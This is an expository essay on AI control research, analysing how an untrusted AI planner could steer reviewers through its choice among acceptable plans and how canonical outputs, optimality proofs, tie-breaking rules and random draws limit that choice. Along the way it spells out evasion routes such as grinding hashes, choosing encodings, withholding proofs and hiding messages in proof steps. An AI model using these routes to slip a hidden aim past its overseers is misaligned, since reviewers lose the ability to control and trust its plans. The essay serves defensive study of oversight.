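# Removing a planner's discretion: canonical outputs and random selection among acceptable plans

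## What a planner still decides after its plans pass review

People who want useful plans from an AI system they do not fully trust can divide the work. One system, the planner, proposes plans but never acts on the world directly. A reviewer, which may be a person, a committee, a program or a mixture, accepts or rejects each plan. A separate executor, such as a contractor, a software pipeline or another AI system with a fixed budget and a deadline, carries out only the plans the reviewer accepts.

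Review protects against bad plans that the reviewer can recognise, but it does much less about the choice among good ones. Most large tasks have many solutions that the reviewer would approve, and these make up the acceptable set. Suppose a hospital wants a purchasing plan for scanners, and any of forty combinations of maker, model and supplier would pass. A planner that proposes only one plan decides which of the forty the hospital gets. If it favours one manufacturer for reasons of its own, it can choose that manufacturer every time, give true arguments for the choice, and pass review because nothing in the plan is wrong.

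A planner's discretion is its freedom to decide which acceptable plan goes ahead. A hidden aim is a goal of the planner that neither the review nor any scoring of the plans captures. Steering means using discretion to make a favoured outcome more likely than it would be under a selection rule the planner does not influence. AI safety researchers have proposed several ways to remove this discretion while keeping the benefit of the planner's work. Some permit the planner only one answer, and others select at random among the acceptable plans.

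### What the choice is worth

The economists Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) model the same situation with human proposers in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*. A proposer privately sees a "basket" of workable policies and offers one to a responder, who can only say yes or no. In their worked example, a policy with characteristic x is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder, and if nothing changes each gets 0, so the responder gains from any policy with x below 2. They draw each x from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the average policy is good for both sides.

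When a basket holds eight policies and the responder can evaluate every proposal, the responder rejects any policy with x above 2, so the proposer offers the one with the largest x below 2. The proposer then gets 1.47 on average and the responder 0.53. This involves no deception, and every approved policy beats the status quo. But the distribution implies that a blind draw among the acceptable policies in the same basket would give the proposer about 0.69 and the responder about 1.31, so even with perfect review the responder gets only roughly 40% of what a blind draw would give.

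Both sides do worse when review is patchy. If the responder can evaluate a proposal only a quarter of the time, it becomes suspicious and rejects about five in six of the proposals it cannot evaluate, although most of them are good for both sides. Average payoffs fall to 0.58 for the proposer and 0.10 for the responder. If the proposer gave up control and a random policy from the whole basket went forward, the payoffs would be 0.90 and 1.03, so even the proposer would gain around 55%. In this example, whatever the proposer gains within the acceptable range, the responder loses. An AI planner may not have that conflict with its users, so its hidden aim could do them no harm or a great deal of it.

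Some data also suggest that AI systems favor certain options when several would do. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents a page of eight products and asked for a good one for a typical person. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one particular fitness watch 45% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. An even split would have been 12.5%. The agents may have chosen that watch for its quality, but they also favored some positions on the page. The researchers estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. Quality cannot explain this difference, because the products were placed at random. Telling the agents to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect.

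Those models are more than a year old, and a bias of this kind is far from a hidden aim. But it still decides outcomes that the request left open, and outsiders can exploit it. Allouah and colleagues gave a seller's AI system the buying agents' past choices and had it rewrite a product description. The product's share of purchases rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying model.

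### From separate roles to a removed choice

Eric Drexler described an early version of the divided arrangement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. One of his concerns is that a system built to produce results has an incentive to skew its estimates of cost and risk to get its advice accepted, because advice that nobody follows produces nothing. Drexler proposes optimizing advice for its expected result *given that the client accepts it*. That quantity does not depend on the probability of acceptance, so the system gains nothing by persuasion. People would then choose from a set of options with different mixes of cost, benefit and risk.

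Scoring plans by how well they would turn out once accepted deals with manipulation of the reviewer, which is a separate problem from the planner's discretion. If twenty plans would turn out equally well, they get the same score, and the planner can offer any of them.

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler describes a scheme in which generative models produce many different proposals, independent critics help to select among them, and separate agents carry out bounded tasks. Most proposals are discarded. The scheme does not specify how capable each system should be, so the planner may be far more capable than the people who review it. In a later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, competing models generate the plans, and people choose among them with AI advice. Drexler also responds there to the objection that the components might collude, arguing that competitors, critics and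 monitors have opposed jobs, which makes a shared improper goal hard to pursue.

That reply carries some weight against conspiracies, but a planner can use its discretion without conspiring with anyone. It can steer the outcome even when the critic is honest and competent, since the critic's job is to find faults and the plan has none. Competing planners help if their leanings differ and someone other than the planners makes the final pick. But planners with similar training may well have similar leanings.

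Asking a planner for a menu of plans gives the reviewer part of the choice. In the classic economic model of a veto, by Romer and Rosenthal (1978), the proposer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), by Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, studies a proposer who is unsure what will survive the veto and offers several options. Under some conditions, the proposer does best by letting the other side choose anything between the status quo and the proposer's own ideal. The proposer offers this range because of its uncertainty, so a planner that predicts its reviewer well has little reason to do the same. The planner also decides which plans go on the menu. This candidate pool is usually a small part of the acceptable set, and the planner still exercises discretion when it leaves a plan out. Ali and colleagues find that a menu too narrow for the size of the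 basket can lower the odds of agreement.

Later writers focus on this remaining choice. Fischer's *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024) considers a powerful system that reliably returns an output good enough to pass a threshold. The user has no guarantee that the output was not also "chosen for a different purpose". Fischer separates the set S of all outputs that pass from a subset D of dangerous ones, which pass and also score very highly on some other objective. The argument depends on D being far smaller than S, which Fischer expects because highly optimized outputs are rare. One commenter on the post disputes this premise, arguing that insecure plans are the normal kind and that a planner only has to leave out a precaution to produce one. If that is right, most acceptable plans share the flaw, and no method of choosing among them will help much.

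*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) states the problem most explicitly, for AI systems that only answer questions. An announced prediction can change the event it predicts, so several different answers may each come true once people hear them. Heitzig calls the system's rule for picking among those answers "a lever it could learn to pull". The system's motive could be as mundane as a preference for worlds that are easier to predict. Heitzig's proposal removes the system's choice among answers but still lets the answers influence people, since people ask in order to be influenced. The same distinction suits planning, because users want a plan to change the world and object only when the planner's own preferences decide which of many acceptable changes they get.

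### One permitted answer, or a draw

There are two ways to remove the planner's choice. The first is to write a rule, before the planner starts work, that permits only one output, called the canonical output. For example, the rule could require the cheapest plan that passes review, and break ties by choosing the plan whose text comes first alphabetically. The planner still has to search for that plan, which may be very hard, but it has no choice about which plan to submit. Any other submission is an error, and anyone who can do the search independently can catch it. Heitzig's construction takes this approach by having the system report a set of values that a mathematical rule determines.

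The second way is to choose at random among acceptable plans. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses a heap of apples to illustrate why this can be safe. If a large heap contains a single rotten apple, a random pick will very probably be sound, whereas a hard search for the "best" apple by a faulty standard may end up choosing among only bad ones. Random selection is therefore safe when bad plans make up a tiny fraction of the acceptable set and the planner controls neither the random numbers nor which plans are in the set.

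A fixed rule can put plan quality first by selecting the plan with the highest score, but it may then select a plan whose score is high only by mistake. A random draw gives a plan that exploits a flaw in the score no better odds than any other, though it takes little account of differences in quality among plans above the bar. Quantilization combines chance with a score by drawing at random from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced it in *New paper* (2015) as the work of its research fellow Jessica Taylor.

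### Counting the choice in bits

Measuring a planner's discretion in bits of choice makes these methods easier to compare. The planner's bits of choice are the base-2 logarithm of the number of options it can choose among. Two options give it one bit, and the eight products on the shopping page give it three. Halving the options removes one bit. Bits from separate free choices add up, so a planner with 10 bits on each of two tasks has 20 in total.

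One example illustrates every method. A planner has found 1,024 plans for a task, and the reviewer would approve all of them. A fixed written function gives each plan a score. The scores are spread evenly from 60 to 100, so the average is 80. Eight of the plans also serve a hidden aim of the planner, and neither the review nor the score distinguishes them from the rest.

If the planner may submit any of the 1,024 acceptable plans, it has log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of choice and is certain to achieve its aim. If a uniform random draw picks the plan, the probability of getting one of the eight that achieve its aim is 8/1,024 = 1/128, or about 0.78%.

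Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes measuring steering as log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that a random selection would do at least as well by the chooser's own preferences. Here p is 1/128, so reaching one of the eight with certainty takes 7 bits of steering.

The planner has 10 bits of freedom, and the hidden aim uses up 7 of them. The planner can use the remaining 3 to choose the best-looking of the eight plans that serve that aim. If the eight are scattered at random through the range of scores, the best of them will score about 96 on average. A reviewer who receives a 96 can't learn from the score why the planner submitted that plan instead of one of the hundred or so that score higher. A planner cut down to 7 bits may still fail to serve the hidden aim. If 128 of the plans are picked at random and the planner chooses freely among those, at least one of the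 eight will be there about 66% of the time.

The uniform draw is a convention for comparison. Yudkowsky's measure needs some prior account of what would happen without optimization, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this explicit by including a default distribution, which can represent what happens if nobody acts or if somebody takes a default action. The number changes with the default. If human planners left to themselves would pick one of the eight plans half the time, a planner certain to pick one of them shows only one bit of steering. The number also depends on how one counts plans. If the list treats ten rewordings of each of the eight as separate plans, the uniform draw picks a plan that serves the hidden aim 80 times in 1,096, or 7.3% of the time, though the plans are the same in substance.

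A plan can also serve the hidden aim by chance, without any steering. Over a hundred independent tasks like this one, uniform draws would produce at least one such plan with a probability of 54%. A single suspicious plan is therefore weak evidence against a planner, while a run of them is much stronger evidence.

The number of bits a planner controls measures how many options it has, not how much harm it can do. A planner with 20 bits over the wording of a schedule may be unable to hurt anyone, but one bit may be enough to choose a bridge that will fail within ten years over a sound one, if the reviewer cannot tell the two designs apart. Commenters on *How to safely use an optimizer* disagree about how much damage a single bit could do. In the 1,024-plan example, the planner would have the same 7 bits whether its hidden aim was to use a font it prefers or to create a concealed way into the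 hospital's network.

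## Requiring the single best plan under a fixed score

If only the highest-scoring plan counts as a valid answer, the planner has nothing left to choose. In the 1,024-plan example, only one plan has the top score of 100, so the planner's 10 bits of choice fall to zero. If the eight plans that serve its hidden aim are scattered randomly among the scores, the chance that one of them scores highest is 8/1,024, or 0.78%, the same as in a blind draw. The users also get a better plan by their own measure, with a score of 100 instead of the blind draw's average of 80.

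The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down which plans are permitted, in a fixed format that leaves out wording and anything else that makes no difference to the executor. Otherwise the best plan exists in thousands of versions and the planner picks among them.
2. Write the score as a program, and freeze it together with its data, such as prices and forecasts, before the planner sees the task.
3. Write down what happens if two plans tie.
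4. Have the planner submit one plan, with a proof that no permitted plan scores higher.
5. Have a separate program recompute the score and check the proof. Reject any plan that fails, however good it looks.

It matters whether the score is fixed before the planner sees the options. Suppose a hospital's score for scanners combines price with image quality. Many different plans come top under some weighting, so a planner that helps to set the weights after seeing the suppliers' offers can look for weights that put its favourite first. It can do the same with forecasts of price and demand.

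A human reviewer can still veto the winning plan, but only after the proof, which covers the written conditions and cannot cover judgements that nobody has written down. After a veto, the planner must prove that its next plan is the best of those that remain.

### When the best plan is unique

The standard guarantee of a single optimum is strict convexity. A cost function f is strictly convex if, for any two different plans x and y, the plan halfway between them costs less than their average:

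f(½x + ½y) < ½f(x) + ½f(y)

If two plans shared the lowest cost, the plan halfway between them would have an even lower cost, which is a contradiction. For a score that the planner maximizes, the corresponding condition is strict concavity. The argument requires the halfway plan to be permitted. It usually is when the plan sets quantities such as hours of scanner time, but not when the plan involves yes-or-no decisions, because no plan lies halfway between buying from one maker and buying from another.

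Viens, Skolfield and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough*. Strongly convex problems, which meet a slightly stricter condition, are guaranteed to have a single optimum, but integer problems, which involve whole-number decisions, are not. For integer problems, they suggest searching exhaustively for every plan that reaches the best score. If the search finds only one, the optimum is unique.

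Linear problems, in which the cost is a weighted sum, are common in planning and can have infinitely many tied optima. In an example from Viens and colleagues, the permitted values of two quantities, x₁ and x₂, form a triangle with corners at (1, 100), (100, 1) and (100, 100). The goal is to maximize x₁. Every point on the right-hand edge reaches the maximum of 100, but x₂ ranges from 1 to 100 along it. The optimal set therefore contains both the best and the worst outcomes for anyone who cares about x₂, and the solver picks arbitrarily among the tied points.

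They also gave the commercial solver Gurobi a toy power network with three nodes. It assigned all the generation to one generator, although a second could have supplied everything at the same cost. An answer like this doesn't show that there was a tie. Ties multiply in larger networks. If each of ten separate parts has two equally cheap solutions, the whole network has 1,024, and a planner free to pick among them regains its 10 bits of discretion without lowering its score.

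### Proving that nothing better exists

A reviewer can usually recompute a plan's score quickly, but showing that no other plan scores higher is much harder. A planner that doesn't have to show this can return a lower-scoring plan that it prefers. In the running example, the planner can submit a 96-point plan that serves its hidden aim and claim it is the best it found. A reviewer who cannot search all 1,024 plans has no grounds to object.

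The planner therefore has to supply a certificate of optimality, which is a proof that a simple program can check. For linear problems, a short one exists whenever an optimum does. Suppose a hospital needs at least 100 hours of scanner time a week, and at least 30 of them must come from supplier A, which has a machine that supplier B lacks. A charges €300 an hour and B charges €200. The planner proposes 30 hours from A and 70 from B, for €23,000. To prove that nothing cheaper will do, it multiplies the first requirement by 200 and the second by 100, and adds them up:

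200(A + B) + 100A ≥ 200 × 100 + 100 × 30

300A + 200B ≥ 23,000

The left side of the last line is the weekly bill, so every permitted plan costs at least €23,000. This kind of limit is called a dual bound. The two multipliers are the whole certificate, and a reviewer can check them by hand without knowing how the planner found them. Here they also prove that the optimum is unique, because a plan that costs €23,000 must meet both requirements exactly, so A = 30 and B = 70.

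The general version has the same form. If the task is to minimize c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0, then any multipliers y ≥ 0 with Aᵀy ≤ c give c·x ≥ b·y for every permitted plan x. The duality theorem of linear programming says that when an optimum exists, some such y makes the two sides equal at the optimal plan. A planner that has solved a linear problem can therefore be required to supply that y as proof that its plan is optimal.

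Proving that a plan is best is harder for integer problems, because one set of multipliers usually leaves a gap between the bound and the best plan's score. Solvers close the gap by splitting the problem into cases, such as plans that buy from maker A and plans that do not, and finding a bound for each. The full proof is a tree of cases, which can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

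People often stop the solver before it has proved that a plan is the best. Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025), in *ORACLE*, a method for mapping possible energy systems, let their solver stop on one kind of integer problem once the optimality gap was down to 10%. That may be sensible when the solver has no aims of its own, but an untrusted planner could choose any plan within the gap for its own reasons.

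If a full proof takes too much computation, other systems can search for a better plan. Finding one refutes the claim that the planner's plan is the best, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that the claim is true, especially when the planner is the strongest searcher available.

### A checker that releases one bit

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* takes the idea of a checked answer to its extreme. Arbital was an online reference work that Yudkowsky co-founded. The page is a dialogue about how to make a question-answering AI safe, in which Alice proposes tighter and tighter restrictions and Bob finds a flaw in each. She begins with a computer sealed in a chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link. Later she limits its answers to a few bits, delivered at controlled times, and suggests asking which of two policies is better. Bob replies that even this answer could steer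 people towards building a hostile AI.

In the final version, people choose a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the usual foundation of set theory. A program checks the proof and outputs 1 or 0. Thermite then destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this might work.

It works because the checker outputs 1 for every valid proof. The AI could encode 1,000 bits in a proof with a thousand steps that each have two valid phrasings, but none of those bits would leave the box. If a statement has no proof, the AI cannot get a 1 unless the checker has a bug. The AI can still cause a 0 by withholding a proof it has found, so a 0 means only that the checker received no valid proof.

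Bob complains that the box is now useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, is provable. Bob answers that the research he cares about seldom depends on a yes-or-no answer to a known question, because most of the work is thinking up the theorems. If the AI proposed theorems itself, it would again have a wide channel for influencing people. Ordinary planning has the same problem, since a hospital would learn that a purchasing plan under €2 million exists without learning what to buy.

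The comments on the Arbital page describe a way to recover the missing answer. They compare the box to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. A user who wants the assignment itself can find it digit by digit, first asking whether a solution starts with 1 or with 0.

Later proposals extend the box in this way to all problems in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. In the running example, each of the 1,024 plans gets a ten-digit binary code. About ten questions of the form "does any plan score above 90?" locate the top score, and ten more about the digits of the code identify the plan that has it. If several plans tied, the same questions would identify the one whose code comes first. The user gets a complete plan, although the planner only answered yes-or-no questions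 that someone else wrote.

Only yes answers are easy to check. The planner supports a yes by showing the checker an example, which the checker verifies and discards. A no requires a proof that no example exists, which is again the problem of certifying an optimum.

If the checker treats silence as a no, the planner can still choose which plan the user gets. Suppose the user wants any one of 1,024 acceptable plans, each with its own 10-bit code, and first asks whether there is one whose code begins with 0. The planner can show an example, which sends the search into that half, or stay silent, which sends it into the other. Ten such choices can lead to any of the plans, so the planner recovers all 10 bits of discretion.

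The search therefore has to stop whenever the planner proves neither answer. The planner can still halt the search, but can no longer redirect it. Interactive proofs, in which the checker poses random challenges the planner cannot foresee, can verify many negative answers that have no known short written proof. But they may require far more work from the planner than solving the problem did.

### Training a system towards one answer

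*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies the demand for a single optimum to the training of an AI system, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true in a given context. Other software determines how the estimates are used, and a guardrail withholds an output if the Predictor forecasts that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

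The design fixes in advance what the Predictor should say. Training starts from a prior, an initial assignment of probabilities to possible models of the world, and a fixed dataset. Bayes' rule then determines the posterior, which is the updated set of probabilities. The paper requires a training objective J, a measure of error, that is zero at this posterior and positive for every other predictor. The posterior is then the unique minimizer. A separate requirement forbids any training signal that depends on what happens in the world after people receive the answers, so training never rewards a predictor for bringing about one outcome rather than another. (An announced prediction can still have several self-consistent values, and the software around the Predictor has to deal with that.)

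Real training stops before the error reaches zero, and many predictors share any given error above zero. A predictor that is slightly wrong about many harmless topics could have the same error as one that is accurate almost everywhere but underestimates danger on exactly the questions the guardrail relies on. A unique target does not by itself rule out the second predictor.

Bengio and colleagues reply that dangerous predictors are rare at every level of error. They group predictors with nearly the same value of J into "loss bands" and consider harms that require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If 1% of predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The calculation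 only gives a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

The theorem bounds the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any given step:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction in any band. After training, the dangerous fraction in every band is therefore at most C × R, and so is the average over all bands, which is the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million.

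The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that both R and C are small. The geometric argument for a small R is that predictors can err in an enormous number of ways, and few of these form the pattern that a particular harm needs. According to the paper's appendix, this argument is weaker if the harmful errors lie in directions where J is nearly flat, because many predictors can then have those errors with little change in J. The argument for a small C is that training has no direct signal towards harm, so any concentration on dangerous predictors would have to come from an accidental correlation with something the training does measure.

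Neither number can be computed in practice. Researchers could search a loss band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. The safety case also assumes that the exact posterior is safe behind its guardrail over a whole deployment. That assumption needs separate support, since many releases that each pass the guardrail could add up to a serious harm. The argument also does not cover harms that require only one or two wrong answers.

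It also does not carry over to a planner that picks its own near-optimal answer. Rarity protects against a process that isn't looking for the rare thing. The eight plans in the running example make up only 0.78% of the total, but a planner with free choice submits one of them every time, which makes C in the theorem 128. Bengio and colleagues' argument depends on training being unlike such a planner, which is plausible for the procedure they describe but remains an assumption.

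### What a small tolerance gives back

Exact optima are hard to prove, so users may be tempted to accept any plan that scores close to the best. In the 1,024-plan example, the scores run evenly from 60 to 100, so neighbouring plans are about 0.04 points apart. Accepting anything within 1 point of the best admits 26 plans, or 4.7 bits of choice. The last column of the table gives the probability that at least one of the eight plans serving the hidden aim is among those accepted, if the eight are scattered at random.

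| Tolerance (points) | Plans accepted | Bits of choice | Hidden aim within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 26 | 4.7 | 19% |
| 4 | 103 | 6.7 | 57% |
| 10 | 256 | 8.0 | 90% |

The first point of tolerance restores almost half of the planner's bits. After that, each doubling of the tolerance adds about one more.

Even when the optimum is unique, a planner allowed to fall slightly short of it may be able to choose among very different plans. Viens and colleagues move one corner of their triangle from (100, 100) to (99, 100), which makes (100, 1) the only optimum. But accepting a 1% loss in x₁ also admits (99, 100), where x₂ is a hundred times as large. Strict convexity does not prevent the problem either, because a strictly convex cost can be very flat near its minimum. If the extra cost grows with the square of the distance from the optimum, cutting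 the tolerance to a quarter only halves the distance a plan can move.

Energy planners use models to find the cheapest mix of power plants, storage and transmission lines that meets demand. To explore the alternatives, researchers cap the total cost slightly above the minimum, then calculate the most and least of each technology that a plan can include without exceeding the cap. This method is called modelling to generate alternatives.

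*The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (Neumann and Brown, 2019) applies the method to a fully renewable European electricity system with 100 locations. The cheapest design costs €246 billion a year. Allowing the cost to rise by 0.5%, or about €1.2 billion, leaves room to vary onshore wind by around 200 gigawatts (GW) in either direction and offshore wind by around 150 GW. Because the model is linear, every total between the extremes is achievable. In steps of 1 GW, the onshore range alone has about 400 settings, which gives the planner about 8.6 bits of discretion in a single number.

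With more slack, whole technologies become optional. Europe could do without onshore wind at 4% above the minimum cost, offshore wind at 7.5%, and solar power at 10%, but it could not drop both kinds of wind together. Even at 10%, the system needs more than 500 GW of wind in total, some hydrogen storage and some extra transmission capacity. So a tolerance leaves some features of the plan fixed, and a reviewer can find out which. A planner with a hidden preference for one industry would still have considerable freedom to favor it.

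These figures assume that the costs in the model are right. A follow-up paper, *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (Neumann and Brown, 2021), varied the costs of wind, solar and storage and solved more than 50,000 optimization problems. The annual cost of battery capacity, for example, ranged from €30 to €125 per kilowatt. Whatever the technology costs within the ranges considered, there was still a broad range of designs near the minimum cost. A disagreement over the last 0.5% of cost is therefore partly a disagreement over the modeller's assumptions, and Neumann and Brown warn that least-cost models can give "a false sense of exactness".

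Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, built uncertainty into the tolerance. They planned investments for an industrial energy system in Germany under several scenarios for energy and carbon prices. A plan's regret in a scenario is how much more it costs than the best plan for that scenario. The most cautious plan keeps the worst regret to 2.2%. When the researchers allowed 3.5%, the range of possible capacities for each technology was on average about 60% as wide as at 10%, so here too a small increase in tolerance gave the planner most of the choice.

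A large share of that range was surplus capacity, which the system would install beyond its needs and leave mostly idle. This is a convenient way for a planner that favours a supplier to use its tolerance, because ordering extra equipment does little to disturb how the rest of the plan operates. The order does use up slack, though, and Schricker and colleagues found that installed surplus capacity narrows the remaining options more than capacity in regular use does.

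Anyone who grants a tolerance should therefore measure the range of plans it allows, and a quick search can miss much of that range. Turan and colleagues tested several common search methods on a model of the Swiss energy system with six kinds of power plant. After 200 runs, none could be shown to have mapped the possible capacities to within 1 GW. Their own method reached 0.1 GW after 144 runs and found designs far from any that some of the other methods had found. Some near-cheapest designs included coal plants with carbon capture, which are absent from the cheapest one.

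*G-ORACLE* (Hajikazemi and Steinke, 2026) has since made the mapping faster by speeding up the step that chooses where to search next. On a European electricity model, that step took the older method more than eight hours by its 94th round, while the new method never needed more than seven seconds for it in 247 rounds. The resulting map covers the total capacities of eight technologies. It does not show how much freedom remains over who builds the plants and exactly where, and a hidden aim may concern those choices.

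Researchers in this field welcome the wide choice of designs because it lets governments accommodate voters who dislike pylons or wind turbines. The choice is good as long as the people affected make it. If an untrusted planner may return any design within 0.5% of the minimum, the planner chooses instead.

### What the score leaves out

Insisting on the exact optimum avoids all this, but it makes the plan depend entirely on the score. An optimizer will give up anything the score omits for the smallest gain in what it includes. In Neumann and Brown's European model, the cheapest system concentrates generation along the coasts and expands the transmission network by 71%, while inland regions produce little electricity. The cost did not include fairness between regions or public acceptance of new power lines. A rule that accepts only the optimum rejects all of the much more even distributions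 that were available for a limited extra cost.

Simplified constraints cause a similar problem. Gurobi's solution for the three-node network was optimal in a model that ignores energy losses in the lines, but Viens and colleagues point out that it is not feasible in a more realistic model of alternating current. Optimal plans are prone to this because they tend to use up every margin the written constraints allow, so an error in a constraint affects them first.

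Mistakes in the score are worse, because the rule favors plans whose scores are too high. Suppose a bug adds 50 points to one of the 1,024 plans. Even if that plan's true score is 60, the lowest of all, its score becomes 110 and it is certain to be chosen, whereas a uniform random draw would pick it about 0.1% of the time. A certificate of optimality would not reveal the bug, because it proves only that the plan is best under the score as written. No other fixed choice has a worst-case guarantee either, a result from the theory of quantilization.

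Discretion also moves to whoever writes the score. Someone who can choose among 1,024 formulas, each of which makes a different plan the winner, has the 10 bits of discretion that the planner lost. The people who supply the data also have some discretion, as the fourfold range in battery costs suggests. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the equivalent risk for their Predictor, but their theorem does not cover it. Someone could engineer the prior or the dataset so that the honest posterior itself steers events towards harm.

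A fixed score may still be worthwhile, because people can read and argue about a short formula more easily than they can inspect a planner's motives. Writing the score before anyone has seen the candidate plans also makes it harder for its author to know whom a given weight will favour. But the score doesn't remove the planner's discretion if the users ask the same planner to draft it, since a planner that can predict which plan wins under each formula can still choose the plan through its choice of formula.

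## Breaking ties by a rule fixed in advance

Even a carefully written score can leave several plans tied for first place, because designers often round scores to the nearest euro or hour and deliberately leave out many details. Suppose all 1,024 plans in the running example score 100. A tie-breaking rule removes the planner's 10 bits of choice by making one of the tied plans the only valid answer. This doesn't reduce quality as measured by the score. The rule can be as arbitrary as alphabetical order, as long as the planner can't influence which plan the rule picks.

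The rule has to cover every tied plan, including those nobody has proposed. If it covers only plans the planner submits, a planner that knows the rule can leave out every plan that would beat its favourite and keep all 10 bits. The planner therefore has to prove that no tied plan ranks ahead of its own, much as it has to prove that no plan scores higher.

### Four rules and what the planner can still influence

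The simplest rule is to write every plan in one format, sort the texts alphabetically and take the first. Yes-or-no questions can find that text one letter at a time, as they found the ten-digit code of the best plan. The planner can influence the result if it chooses any of the names used in the texts. For example, if it numbers the suppliers' offers while collecting them, it can give its favourite the number 1.

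Alphabetical order treats two wordings of the same plan as two plans. A standard form merges them by replacing free text with fixed terms and putting the steps in a fixed order. Ten steps that don't depend on each other can come in 3,628,800 orders, which gives the planner 21.8 bits of choice that doesn't change the plan. Sorting the steps removes that choice. If some steps have to come before others, the rule can repeatedly take the alphabetically first step whose prerequisites are complete. A planner can still keep some choice by inventing a prerequisite, or by varying a detail that the form doesn't merge, such as ordering 101 boxes of gloves instead of 100. The form can also merge plans that differ in ways that matter. For example, two deliveries may look interchangeable even though their order decides which ward gets a working scanner first.

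A standard form usually leaves several plans tied, so a second rule is needed to choose among them. Choosing the plan with the shortest description favours simple plans and discourages padding, but the length depends on the vocabulary. If the format has a three-letter code for one manufacturer and spells out the name of another, the first has an advantage, which a planner that helped to compile the codes may have arranged. Many plans also have descriptions of equal length. If each of the 1,024 plans has a ten-digit binary code, this rule doesn't separate any of them.

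The last common rule uses a hash function, a published procedure that turns any text into a number. The same text always gives the same number, but a small change in the text gives a completely different one. The rule chooses the tied plan with the lowest hash, so neither a plan's meaning nor its place in the alphabet gives it an advantage. But the planner can calculate hashes too, and if it supplies even one name in the text, it can try different spellings until its favourite plan gets a very low number. Trying ten thousand spellings takes an ordinary computer well under a second and would give the favourite a 91% chance of beating 1,023 other plans.

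A hash also makes the result harder to check. The hashes follow no usable pattern, so the letter-by-letter search doesn't work. In practice, someone has to list all the tied plans and hash each one, which is easy for 1,024 plans but impossible for 2¹⁰⁰.

### Whoever picks the encoding picks the plan

Most of these rules operate on the text of a plan, so they depend on the encoding, which is how the format turns a plan into text. Suppose a hospital has to close each of its three scanners for a day of servicing between Monday and Wednesday. Scanner 1 is in Surgery, scanner 2 in Cardiology and scanner 3 in Emergency. Three schedules have the same score, and the rule picks the first in alphabetical or numerical order. The table lists the scanners in the order they close, from Monday to Wednesday.

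| Schedule | Written with scanner numbers | Written with department names |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 | Surgery, Cardiology, Emergency |
| Y | 2, 3, 1 | Cardiology, Emergency, Surgery |
| Z | 3, 1, 2 | Emergency, Surgery, Cardiology |

Schedule X comes first if the format uses numbers, and Y comes first if it uses names. If the hospital calls its third department Accident and Emergency, Z comes first. Anyone who can choose the format can choose any of the three schedules, and each format looks reasonable.

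Larger tasks offer more of these decisions. A format might list days before or after departments, write dates with the day or the month first, and sort in ascending or descending order. Ten such either-or decisions give 1,024 formats. If each format orders the 1,024 tied plans as if at random, there is a 99.97% chance that at least one format puts one of the eight plans serving the hidden aim first. A planner that chooses the format after finding the tied plans can therefore almost always get a plan that serves the hidden aim.

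Description length has the same weakness. By a standard theorem, the shortest descriptions of an object in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The choice of language therefore matters little when one plan is vastly simpler than another. But the constant can be thousands of bits, and the shortest descriptions of two tied plans may differ by only three or four, so the choice of language can determine which plan is selected.

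### Demanding the shortest proof

Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask an oracle AI, a system that acts on the world only through its answers. One entrant wanted the oracle to prove theorems in a formal language, and assumed that a valid formal proof could not contain a hidden message. Stuart Armstrong, the AI safety researcher who ran the contest, replied that it is easy to hide one by adding unnecessary lemmas and steps.

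The commenter Gurkenglas suggested asking for something closer to unique, such as the shortest proof of the theorem. The oracle would also have to give a simple checking program a proof that no shorter one exists. People would never see this second proof, as in Arbital's provability oracle.

There may be more than one shortest proof, because a step can have two equally long phrasings. Another commenter proposed an alphabetical ordering that would make the oracle take whichever available path came first, but doubted that any such ordering could close every channel for hidden information. That doubt is reasonable if the oracle applies the ordering step by step, since people may disagree about what counts as a step. It is weaker if the rule compares whole proofs as texts, because exactly one of the shortest texts comes first alphabetically.

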